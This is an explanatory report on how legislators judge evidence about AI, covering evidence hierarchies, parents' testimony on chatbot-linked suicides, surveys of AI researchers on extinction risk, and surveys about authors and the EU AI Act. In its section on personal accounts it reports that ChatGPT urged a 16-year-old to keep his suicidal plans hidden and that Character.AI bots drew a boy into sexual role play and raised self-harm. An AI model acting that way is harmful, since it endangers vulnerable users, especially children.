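# The Quality of the Evidence Legislators Rely On When Regulating AI

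## What legislators need evidence for, and what makes it good

In lawmaking, evidence is any information that gives legislators a reason to believe something about a problem or a rule they might make to address it. Most evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from outside the legislature. Companies, researchers, campaigners, officials and members of the public send written submissions, speak at hearings, answer government consultations or lobby in private. These routes make up a legislature's evidence intake, and the evidence ranges from one person's story to a controlled experiment.

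On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons opened a long-running inquiry into AI by hearing from former employees of two large AI companies, and then from the companies' representatives. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's members promised to test the accounts of government, regulators and industry "against independent evidence and the experience of those affected". To keep that promise, they have to know what they want the evidence for and how to tell good evidence from bad.

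Who weighs the evidence depends on the place. In the UK the government introduces most of the bills that become law, both Houses of Parliament can amend them, and committees recommend changes that ministers may refuse. The UK has no statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as the same committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its first report from the inquiry. In the European Union the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text, as they did for the AI Act of 2024. In the United States any member of Congress can introduce a bill, both chambers can amend it, and the president signs or vetoes the result. Congress leaves much of the detail to federal agencies, which generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public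 comments and consider them before issuing the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). In September 2026 Duball reported that the federal government would stick to self-regulation for the major developers (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The states legislate too. California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers how the state is implementing it.

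### Four questions

Suppose a legislator hears that software for ranking job applicants turns away disabled people. She can ask whether this happens, how often, what causes it, and what a particular rule, such as requiring annual audits of the software, would change. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a harm happens. For example, a rejected job applicant with the employer's records could show that hiring software can cause harm, but even a thousand such cases would not show how often it does.

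To know how often a harm occurs, a legislator needs a denominator, meaning the total number of people, uses or systems among which the harms occurred. If fifty people report dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, the rate depends on whether a thousand people or a hundred million asked it for advice. For AI, the denominator is often missing. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) included what people do with the large general-purpose models, and in what proportions, among the key evidence that remained very minimal, although a single AI conference received more than 25,000 submissions that year.

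Cause is harder to establish, because two things can occur together without one producing the other. If firms that adopt AI cut more jobs than other firms, the AI may have replaced staff, or firms already in trouble may be buying AI to save money. A researcher would find the same association in both cases, but slowing the adoption of AI would save jobs only in the first, so the difference matters to someone drafting a law.

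Evidence of what a proposed rule would change is harder to find because the rule does not exist yet. Legislators have to rely on evidence from places that already have a similar rule, on small-scale experiments, or on forecasts. Where a similar rule exists, researchers try to work out what would have happened without it. In a randomised trial, they assign people or organisations to the measure by chance so that the groups do not differ systematically in any other way, but this is impossible for most laws because they apply to everyone from the same day. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 5*, a guide for health policymakers, also lists the interrupted time series, in which researchers measure an outcome at many points before and after a policy begins and look for a break in the trend. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an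 evaluation* also includes theory-based methods, which evaluators use to examine whether a measure had an effect, how and why it did, and what part the surrounding circumstances played.

The table shows how the kinds of evidence that usually reach legislators relate to the four questions. The entries apply when the people who produced the evidence did their work well.

| Kind of evidence | Does the harm happen? | How often? | What causes it? | What would a rule change? |
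|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Yes, if records support it | No | Gives leads | Little |
| Survey of a random sample | Yes, for things people notice | Yes | Association only | What people expect or would accept |
| Consultation response | Gives leads | No | Gives leads | Practical problems in the draft |
| Commissioned study or lobbying paper | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Often the cost of complying |
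| Incident database | Yes | Not without a denominator | Gives leads | Little, since reporting habits shift |
| Testimony | Yes, from a first-hand witness | Rarely | An explanation to test | Informed judgement |
| Safety test of an AI system | What the system can do | Only under test conditions | Yes, if testers vary one thing at a time | Whether a safeguard holds in the test |
| Trial or before-and-after comparison | Yes | Within the group studied | Yes | Yes, for similar settings |

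### Five tests of quality

Even within a row of the table, the quality of evidence varies widely. A legislator without scientific training can learn a lot about how good a piece of evidence is by checking five things.

Evidence is better when its source is independent, so it matters who produced it, who paid for it and what they stand to gain. Findings from a company with an interest in the result can still be true, and on AI that company is sometimes the only one with the data, but its interest makes the public more likely to see only the favourable results. Advisers and officials can have such interests too. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, concerned the chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. He had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic, the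 developer of the Claude models, and intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister whether some conflicts are too large to manage through recusal, which means stepping aside from particular decisions.

A good check on a method is to ask whether it would have given a different answer if the claim were false. For example, testers who want to know if a chatbot helps people make a poison learn little from seeing it give correct chemistry. They need to compare people who have the chatbot with people who have only a search engine. Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and methodologically sound. He counts theory, evaluations of models, observations of systems in use and simulations as possible sources, so the type of method alone doesn't determine whether evidence is rigorous.

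The sample is the set of people or things that the researchers actually examined. The most common problem with samples is self-selection, which arises when people choose whether to respond and those who do differ from those who do not. If illustrators and AI firms send most of the replies to a consultation on AI and copyright, the replies do not show what the public thinks. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments that people and organisations had chosen to send to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related matters. They then excluded 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, as unlikely to contain much substance, and about 80 percent of the excluded comments came from individuals. This was reasonable for a study of how commenters cite research, but it further narrowed a sample already limited to people who had decided to write. Samples can also be too narrow in tests of AI models, where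 results for one version, tested with questions in English, may not hold for its successor or for questions in Welsh.

Good evidence is open to checking by other people. The traditional check is peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it, but much AI research circulates as preprints, which are made public before that stage. The International Scientific Report on AI, a synthesis by 96 experts, did not require its sources to be peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, the experts relied on their own judgement of a source's originality, its impact, and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. For tests of AI models, openness includes describing the test conditions. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani asked for outside testers' results to be published, along with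 how much time and what level of access the testers had.

Legislators can be unable to check evidence even when it exists and its source is willing to discuss it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company broadly agreed with its conclusions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that opened the October inquiry, asked for the full text. Anthropic declined, saying the redacted passages could help other developers if made public. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

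Good evidence also bears on the question the legislator asked, whereas sound research often answers a related one. A trial might establish that a tutoring chatbot raises test scores over one term, but a committee would learn nothing from it about what the company does with the pupils' data. The opinion article *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* (Leaton Gray, 2026) suggests that England, after 15 years of building a system to find out whether teaching methods work, may discover with the arrival of AI that it has become very good at answering the wrong questions. Research can also be out of date, since researchers may publish on a model that its developer has already replaced. A working group of the science advisers to England's education ministry drew up eight principles for such cases, which the ministry published as *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing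 technology* (Department for Education, 2026).

### Hierarchies of evidence

Medicine uses hierarchies of evidence as a shortcut for judging some aspects of its quality. A Canadian task force on health examinations introduced the first hierarchy in 1979, and the physician David Sackett developed it into a pyramid in 1989, according to *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias*. The usual version ranks studies by design. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure, and randomised trials are at the top. Studies that follow groups of people without assigning them to a treatment rank lower, and reports of single cases and expert opinions are at the bottom. Designs are ranked this way because some leave more room than others for bias to produce the result.

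Medicine's evidence pyramid works for AI policy when the question is what a measure does and someone can run the experiment. For example, researchers can test whether a label on AI-made images makes viewers less likely to believe them by showing it to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing the two groups. The pyramid suits many other questions poorly. Researchers cannot run a trial of a catastrophic accident, and a harm that has not yet happened leaves no cases to review. The evidence about such a harm consists of laboratory tests, models and expert judgement, which rank low in the pyramid or fall outside it. Bommasani pointed out in the Stanford interview that health policy relies on trials while economic policy accepts forecasts, and that what counts as credible for AI is still unsettled. How much proof legislators should wait for is a separate dispute. Casper, Krueger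 and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads to the neglect of some risks.

Specialists in evidence found the pyramid too narrow well before legislators took up AI. From 1999, Australia's medical research council had a four-level hierarchy for judging treatments. *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* reports that people came to use it for other questions, and to treat a study's level as a full appraisal of its quality. *What counts as good evidence?* (Nutley, Powell and Davies, 2013) collected the objections from social policy that rankings by design undervalue good observational studies, and that people who read only the top ranks miss useful evidence and learn too little about why a programme works, for whom and in what circumstances. Health bodies answered part of this criticism with GRADE,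 a system in which reviewers start from the study design and then adjust the rating for such things as flaws in the studies, conflicting results, indirect evidence, and signs that unfavourable findings went unpublished.

A more thorough remedy is to rank designs separately for each question. In *Matching the right study design to decision-maker questions*, Mansilla, Guyatt and colleagues (2024) asked methods specialists to do this for 40 types of question. For the benefits and early harms of a policy option, the panel put the randomised trial first, as the pyramid does. For harms that appear late, it preferred studies that look back through records, including databases of adverse events. It chose qualitative research for learning how the people involved see a problem, and a structured poll of experts for judging whether an option is feasible, although the pyramid puts expert opinion at the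 bottom. The panel reached no consensus on how to study a problem's causes. It had only 21 members in the first round and eight in the second, so its rankings are a rough guide.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built a scale that is meant to keep the pyramid while allowing for its limits. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes the scale, which Nesta made for Policy Atlas, an AI tool that searches for research on what other governments have tried. Expert opinion earns one star and a systematic review five. A language model reads each document's title and abstract and assigns it a category, which sets the starting score. The software then applies simple rules, such as a penalty when a study of cause and effect has a small sample. For a group of studies on the same kind of policy, it takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if, for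 instance, only one study supports the policy. Nesta checked the sorting against 90 documents that people had labelled by hand, and the best model agreed with the human label 76.7 percent of the time.

Nesta concedes that no single ranking suits every policy area. Its example is adult social care, where a small study of how people experienced a service may be exactly what a policymaker needs. The tool therefore still shows low-ranked documents and explains each rating. But the rules Nesta describes don't take into account who paid for a study. A company's well-designed trial of its own product would get the same stars as a university's, and a legislator would still have to look up the funding.

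## Personal accounts of harm

A personal account is someone's description of a harm they suffered or saw happen. Medical hierarchies of evidence rank single cases near the bottom, yet the accounts of a few bereaved parents have been central to American lawmaking on chatbots since 2025. These accounts are more detailed than most because the parents also had written records of their children's conversations with chatbots.

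### The hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025 a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley heard sworn testimony from three parents, officially recorded in the committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Megan Garcia of Florida spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after months on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She testified that the chatbots drew him into sexual role play and never urged him to find human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. Matthew Raine of California described the death of his son Adam, 16, who had begun using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for homework. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son had started to harm himself when a Character.AI chatbot raised the subject. He is alive but was in residential treatment at the time of the hearing.

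Two experts followed. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported on tests of chatbots, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association spoke about adolescent development. Hawley had also invited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and executives of other companies. None came, so nobody in the room disputed the parents' version of events.

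Two days later, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, citing the parents' testimony. His announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), described children lost to suicide "at the hands of AI chatbots", which presents the chatbots' part in the deaths as established.

### The GUARD Act and California's laws

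Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 at a press conference with parents present, as his office reported in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The bill would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) for anyone under 18, require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit or produce sexual content.

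According to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), more than 400 parents wrote to the Judiciary Committee before it voted on 30 April 2026, and Garcia and Maria Raine, Adam's mother, attended the vote. The committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0, which Fox News attributed to the families' stories in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, making it eligible for a vote of the full chamber, and Hawley pressed the majority leader, John Thune, to hold one. The House of Representatives would also have to pass the bill, but in September its Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that it would not act on AI before a recess lasting past the November election, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

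California's legislature passed SB 243, which Garcia had supported, a few days before the Senate hearing, so the hearing cannot have prompted the law. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

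On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Maria Raine held her son's photograph at the event. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027.

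The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against legislating out of moral panic and asks for safeguards aimed at documented harms. The parents provide strong evidence on some points but very little on others.

### What the conversations establish

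A chat log is better evidence of what a chatbot said than a person's memory. Matthew Raine testified that over six months ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times to his son Adam, six times as often as Adam had. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. If the log is genuine, it proves that a publicly available product wrote those words to a 16-year-old.

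The log also helps explain how a safeguard failed. Senator Amy Klobuchar, citing Raine's written testimony, pointed out that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. He ignored the referrals and the conversation went on as before. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, on the day the family sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

This detail is useful to anyone drafting a rule because it shows that a referral alone may not be enough. Under Adam's Law, an operator that detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An operator could choose the second option, which is close to what Adam received. The law's audits and risk assessments may reveal this weakness, but a legislator who had read only a summary of the case could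 easily miss it.

Even a complete chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, because it records only what was written. Matthew Raine believes that his son Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently on the night it discouraged him from alerting his family, and he may be right. In its November 2025 reply to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the system had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer rejected that defence. A complete log would leave both readings possible.

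Jane Doe's account is the closest to evidence of causation. She said that her son had never harmed himself before, and that the message that introduced the idea, which she found later, had the same date as the first injuries she saw. A doctor would take that sequence seriously, but a teenager who is becoming ill may steer conversations towards dark subjects, and parents searching for an explanation notice the details that fit it. Raine recognised only in hindsight that Adam had been avoiding him in the last month of Adam's life.

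Legislators also see only part of the record. Hawley displayed selected messages on posters. Garcia's lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages, but she had not been allowed to read them because Character.AI's developer claimed them as trade secrets. Courts could have examined such material in full and let both sides contest it. No jury will do so in the lawsuits brought by Garcia and several other families, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle them in January 2026.

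The details of an account can change even within one hearing. Jane Doe said in her opening statement that Character.AI had argued that a contract capped its liability at $100. When Hawley questioned her, he called this an offer of $100, and she agreed. Senators Durbin and Blackburn then also called it an offer. A liability cap is a legal defence, not a proposed payment, so a committee member who wanted to cite the episode would need to check the court papers.

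### Why a count of deaths proves little

After a few well-publicised deaths, it is natural to ask how many people have died after using a chatbot. The answer will be a large number whether or not chatbots do any harm. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 for every 100,000 people. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and that chatbots have no effect at all on suicide. Multiplying the two figures gives the deaths to expect among users in a year:

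1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000

That is about 1,700 deaths a week. If all these people use a chatbot every week, about that many will die each week within days of using one, for unrelated reasons.

This calculation is rough because the suicide rate varies with age, sex and country, and is much lower among young teenagers than among adults, but the same reasoning applies to teenagers. Torney told the subcommittee that three in four American teenagers had used AI companions. If that is correct and the companions have no effect on suicide risk, about three in four teenagers who die by suicide will have used one.

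Counts of reported cases could also miss a real effect. If chatbots raised users' risk by a tenth, there would be 99,000 deaths a year instead of 90,000, and the increase would go unnoticed because families and journalists find only a small fraction of these deaths. If chatbots lowered the risk by a tenth, 9,000 fewer people would die each year. Few of those people would know that chatbots had helped them, and their parents would not be invited to testify. To detect either effect, researchers have to compare the death rate of users with that of similar people who do not use chatbots.

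Unlike deaths among users, the content of a conversation can be informative without a base rate. Some users will die even if the product is harmless, but a safe product would not be expected to encourage a child to hide suicidal plans, so a single authentic example is strong evidence of a defect. Garcia went further and told the senators that her son's was "not a rare or isolated case". She had spoken to other affected parents, which supports the claim that there are more cases but doesn't show how common they are.

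### Figures from the company and from researchers

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company had recently reported. It also estimated that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

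Legislators can learn from these numbers how often people in distress turn to ChatGPT, but not how many were worse off afterwards. Some may have been helped. The figures depend on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods, and the company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. A committee would learn far more if outside researchers could follow what happened to these users while protecting their privacy.

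Studies of chatbots and mental health have so far mostly measured milder outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but this is only an association because participants chose how much to use it. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have done better without one.

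*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Because it surveyed them only once, it cannot show whether AI use contributes to depressive symptoms or depressed people turn to chatbots more.

The clearest evidence of an effect is favourable, but it concerns a chatbot built for therapy rather than a companion app. Heinz and colleagues tested the chatbot, Therabot, in a 2025 trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Those with depression who received it saw their symptoms fall by 51 percent on average, a significantly greater improvement than in a control group that waited for access. Clinical staff monitored the conversations. The result suggests that a carefully supervised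 chatbot can help adults, but it provides little evidence about how companion apps affect teenagers who use them alone.

None of these studies was designed to detect an effect on suicide. At a rate of 9 suicides a year per 100,000 people, a trial of a thousand participants would probably record none, so researchers would need to link chatbot use to the health records of millions of people. At the hearing, Prinstein told Senator Katie Britt that "desperately more research" was needed on long-term effects.

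### Whether stories move legislators more than data

Senator Dick Durbin told the hearing that his committee had united behind earlier bills on children's online safety because families had told their stories. Experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers* (2011), Brownson and colleagues sent 291 state officials one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, chosen at random. Each brief was built around either a story or data and used either state or local figures. Legislators said they were most likely to use the data brief with state figures, while legislative staff preferred the story with state figures. These preferences were self-reported, and legislators may not like to admit that they prefer an anecdote.

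In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI. They randomly varied whether the message offered a story or expert information, then recorded who opened it and followed its links. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, even on such a technical subject. However, opening an email or following a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the experiment did not reproduce the experience of hearing a parent speak in person in front of cameras.

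Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that people gave more money when shown one named child than when shown statistics about millions in need. Adding the statistics to the child's story reduced what people gave. If legislators react in the same way, adding a table of statistics to a parent's statement may not lead a committee to the balanced judgement it wants.

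Stories can nevertheless reveal harms that nobody is measuring yet. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she started using chatbots and died by suicide within a year. She died in 2023, but Klobuchar told the hearing that Juliana's parents had learned of the conversations only in 2025. Official suicide statistics record the cause of death but not the software a person had been using, so her case would have looked like any other. Jane Doe said her son's psychologist had responded that a chatbot "isn't real". Garcia had begun telling every paediatrician and therapist she met about companion apps so that they could ask patients about them.

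Accounts like these can also lead researchers to measure the harm. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, then heard from users and worried relatives who described just that. He and his colleagues later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose use appeared to have had harmful consequences. That count is probably too low, because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. The researchers also could not prove that the chatbots caused the harm.

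## Surveys of researchers, workers and the public

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and count the answers. This shows what share of respondents gave each answer, which a collection of personal accounts cannot do. The result depends on who receives the questions, who replies, how the questions are worded and whether anyone could know the answers. Well-known surveys on AI have weaknesses in all four areas.

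### Who is asked and who answers

The best way to choose people for a survey is to draw a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center, for example, recruits Americans to its survey panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses. If 1,000 randomly selected people all answer, chance will rarely put the result more than about three percentage points from the truth. This is the margin of error reported with polls.

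The margin leaves out the people who never reply. Suppose that 15 percent of the people contacted answer a questionnaire, and 40 percent of those say yes to a question. The known yes answers, as a share of everyone contacted, are

0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

or 6 percent. The other 85 percent might have said anything. If all of them would have said no, the true share is 6 percent. If all of them would have said yes, it is

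0.06 + 0.85 = 0.91

The true share could therefore be anywhere between 6 and 91 percent, unless the people who did not reply resemble those who did. Surveying more people does not narrow this range if the response rate stays the same. Thirty replies from 200 people give the same range as 3,000 replies from 20,000.

Neither extreme is likely, so a moderate difference is more useful to test. If the people who did not reply were half as likely to say yes, the true share would be 0.06 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.23, or 23 percent instead of 40. A gap of that size is plausible when the topic affects who replies. Someone who has lost work to AI has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it than a colleague who hasn't.

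### AI researchers on extinction

The most prominent surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 the group contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading conferences and received 738 replies, a 17 percent response rate, according to AI Impacts. In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported 2,778 replies, or 15 percent, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

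Each respondent to the 2023 survey saw one of three versions of the question about extinction, chosen at random. In all three, permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity counted as equivalent to extinction.

| Respondents gave the probability of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
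| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yet the researchers who read the narrower question, in the second row, gave a higher median. The same medians of 5 and 10 percent appeared in 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered those two versions.

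Depending on the version of the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. One legislator could therefore cite the survey to say that about half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, while an opponent could cite it to say that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance. Both would probably leave out that 85 percent of the researchers contacted did not answer, that "extinction" here includes outcomes in which people survive, and that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

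Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more eager to reply. Grace's *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this produced the 5 percent median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median as everyone else.

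Non-response may still have distorted the results. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of risk, so their underrepresentation pushed the result the other way. In an earlier survey of the same field, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents had less-cited publications than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. Such comparisons can only cover facts that researchers can look up, which do not include non-respondents' views on extinction.

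Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI. Before the event, they answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The two surveys also differed in date and answer format, but people who attend such an event are hardly representative of the public.

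Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not know the answer because, as Grace and colleagues concede, they are experts on AI and not on forecasting. Their predictions also shifted with small changes in the question. They gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The even-chance date for tasks was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. In related research on the public, college graduates' estimates of existential risk were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

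*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be unconcerned because they have not read the arguments, or they may never have been worried enough to read them.

Legislators can still use the surveys to answer anyone who says that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously. In 2023, 38 percent of 2,704 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That is about a thousand published AI researchers, whatever the non-respondents believe. The surveys are much weaker evidence that the probability of such outcomes is 5 percent, or any other number.

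### Authors and lost work

The Society of Authors, the UK's largest trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators had already lost work because of generative AI, and that 65 percent of fiction writers expected it to reduce their future income.

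There were 787 replies, so the response rate was at most 6.3 percent. If 36 percent of the replies to a question are yes, the true share could be anywhere between about 2 and 96 percent, depending on how the people who didn't reply would have answered. The headline figures for illustrators and translators each come from only part of the 787. The union also has a clear interest in the subject, and its members knew what it was campaigning for. These weaknesses don't mean the losses were imaginary, since a translator whose publisher has told her that it now uses software knows why she lost the commission.

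Many others cannot know whether they have lost work to AI. An illustrator who stops hearing from a client may have lost the work to an image generator, a cheaper illustrator or a budget cut. When the Australian Society of Authors asked whether respondents had lost job opportunities to generative AI, 6 percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 47 percent were unsure. These figures are hard to compare with the British ones, which cover two of the most exposed professions. An "unsure" option is important in a question like this because people who have to choose between yes and no will guess. Publishers Weekly reported that in a much larger British survey, of 13,574 members of a society that collects royalties for authors, 77 percent did not know whether AI developers had used their work for training.

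The figures also changed meaning as others repeated them. 80 Level, a website for digital artists, announced that a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators had lost their jobs, although a freelancer can lose one commission and keep working. Later, trade associations from the creative industries used the same 36 and 26 percent in a report calling on the government to regulate AI. There, according to Publishers Weekly, the percentages referred to "cancelled or redirected commissions". Before quoting such a number, a committee should check the original questionnaire. It could also ask publishers for their commissioning records, which would show how much work had disappeared.

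### Start-ups and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The number of businesses the law would burden therefore depended on how many systems were high-risk. The European Commission's impact assessment assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be. In December 2022, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on the text, appliedAI (2022), a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, published a survey of 113 start-ups in the EU that produced an estimate of 33 to 50 percent. Half of the start-ups believed that the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe.

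The upper end of the range, 50 percent, seems to come from counting respondents who were unsure how their system would be classified. According to the French news site ActuIA, about 33 percent of respondents classified their own system as high-risk, and another 15 percent were unsure. The high-risk share would reach 48 percent only if every unsure founder was running a high-risk system. Respondents were making a legal judgement about a draft that legislators were still changing, and 35 percent of the start-ups had not been familiar with the Act before the survey.

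The two estimates also have different denominators, so both could be roughly right. The Commission's covers AI systems in general, including the many that do routine work inside ordinary companies, while the survey's covers only products from start-ups whose founders chose to respond. Founders who expected heavy duties had more reason to respond, and all respondents had an interest in lighter rules.

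The survey also included investors. Hub France IA (2022), a French association that published the same survey, highlighted that 73 percent of venture capital respondents expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. ActuIA counted seven funds, but no whole number out of seven gives 73 percent, so the number of funds or respondents must have been different. Even so, a percentage implies too much precision for such a small group.

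The appliedAI Institute's later project *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* avoided part of the problem by having researchers classify 628 German start-ups instead of relying on founders' answers. They too found a share of high-risk companies well above the Commission's assumption, which suggests that the first result was not only due to who replied. But they reported that missing product details made classification difficult, and the sample again consisted of start-ups.

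### The public, and polls about bills

Surveys of the general public usually have better samples than surveys of a profession. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey that the nonprofit Common Sense Media published in October, with a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models.

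Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules on chatbots, but its interest is less of a concern here because the question is about behaviour, and a child generally knows whether she has used a chatbot. The word "representative" needs checking in any survey, however, because it can mean that researchers selected people at random or only that they adjusted a group of volunteers to match the country's mix of ages, sexes and regions. Such volunteers may still differ from the public in other ways, such as spending more time online.

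Opinions on a bill are harder to measure, because most people have never heard of it, so the pollster has to describe it. In the summer of 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll whose question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies leaving the state. More respondents opposed the bill than supported it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned polls with questions about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and a clear majority of respondents supported the bill.

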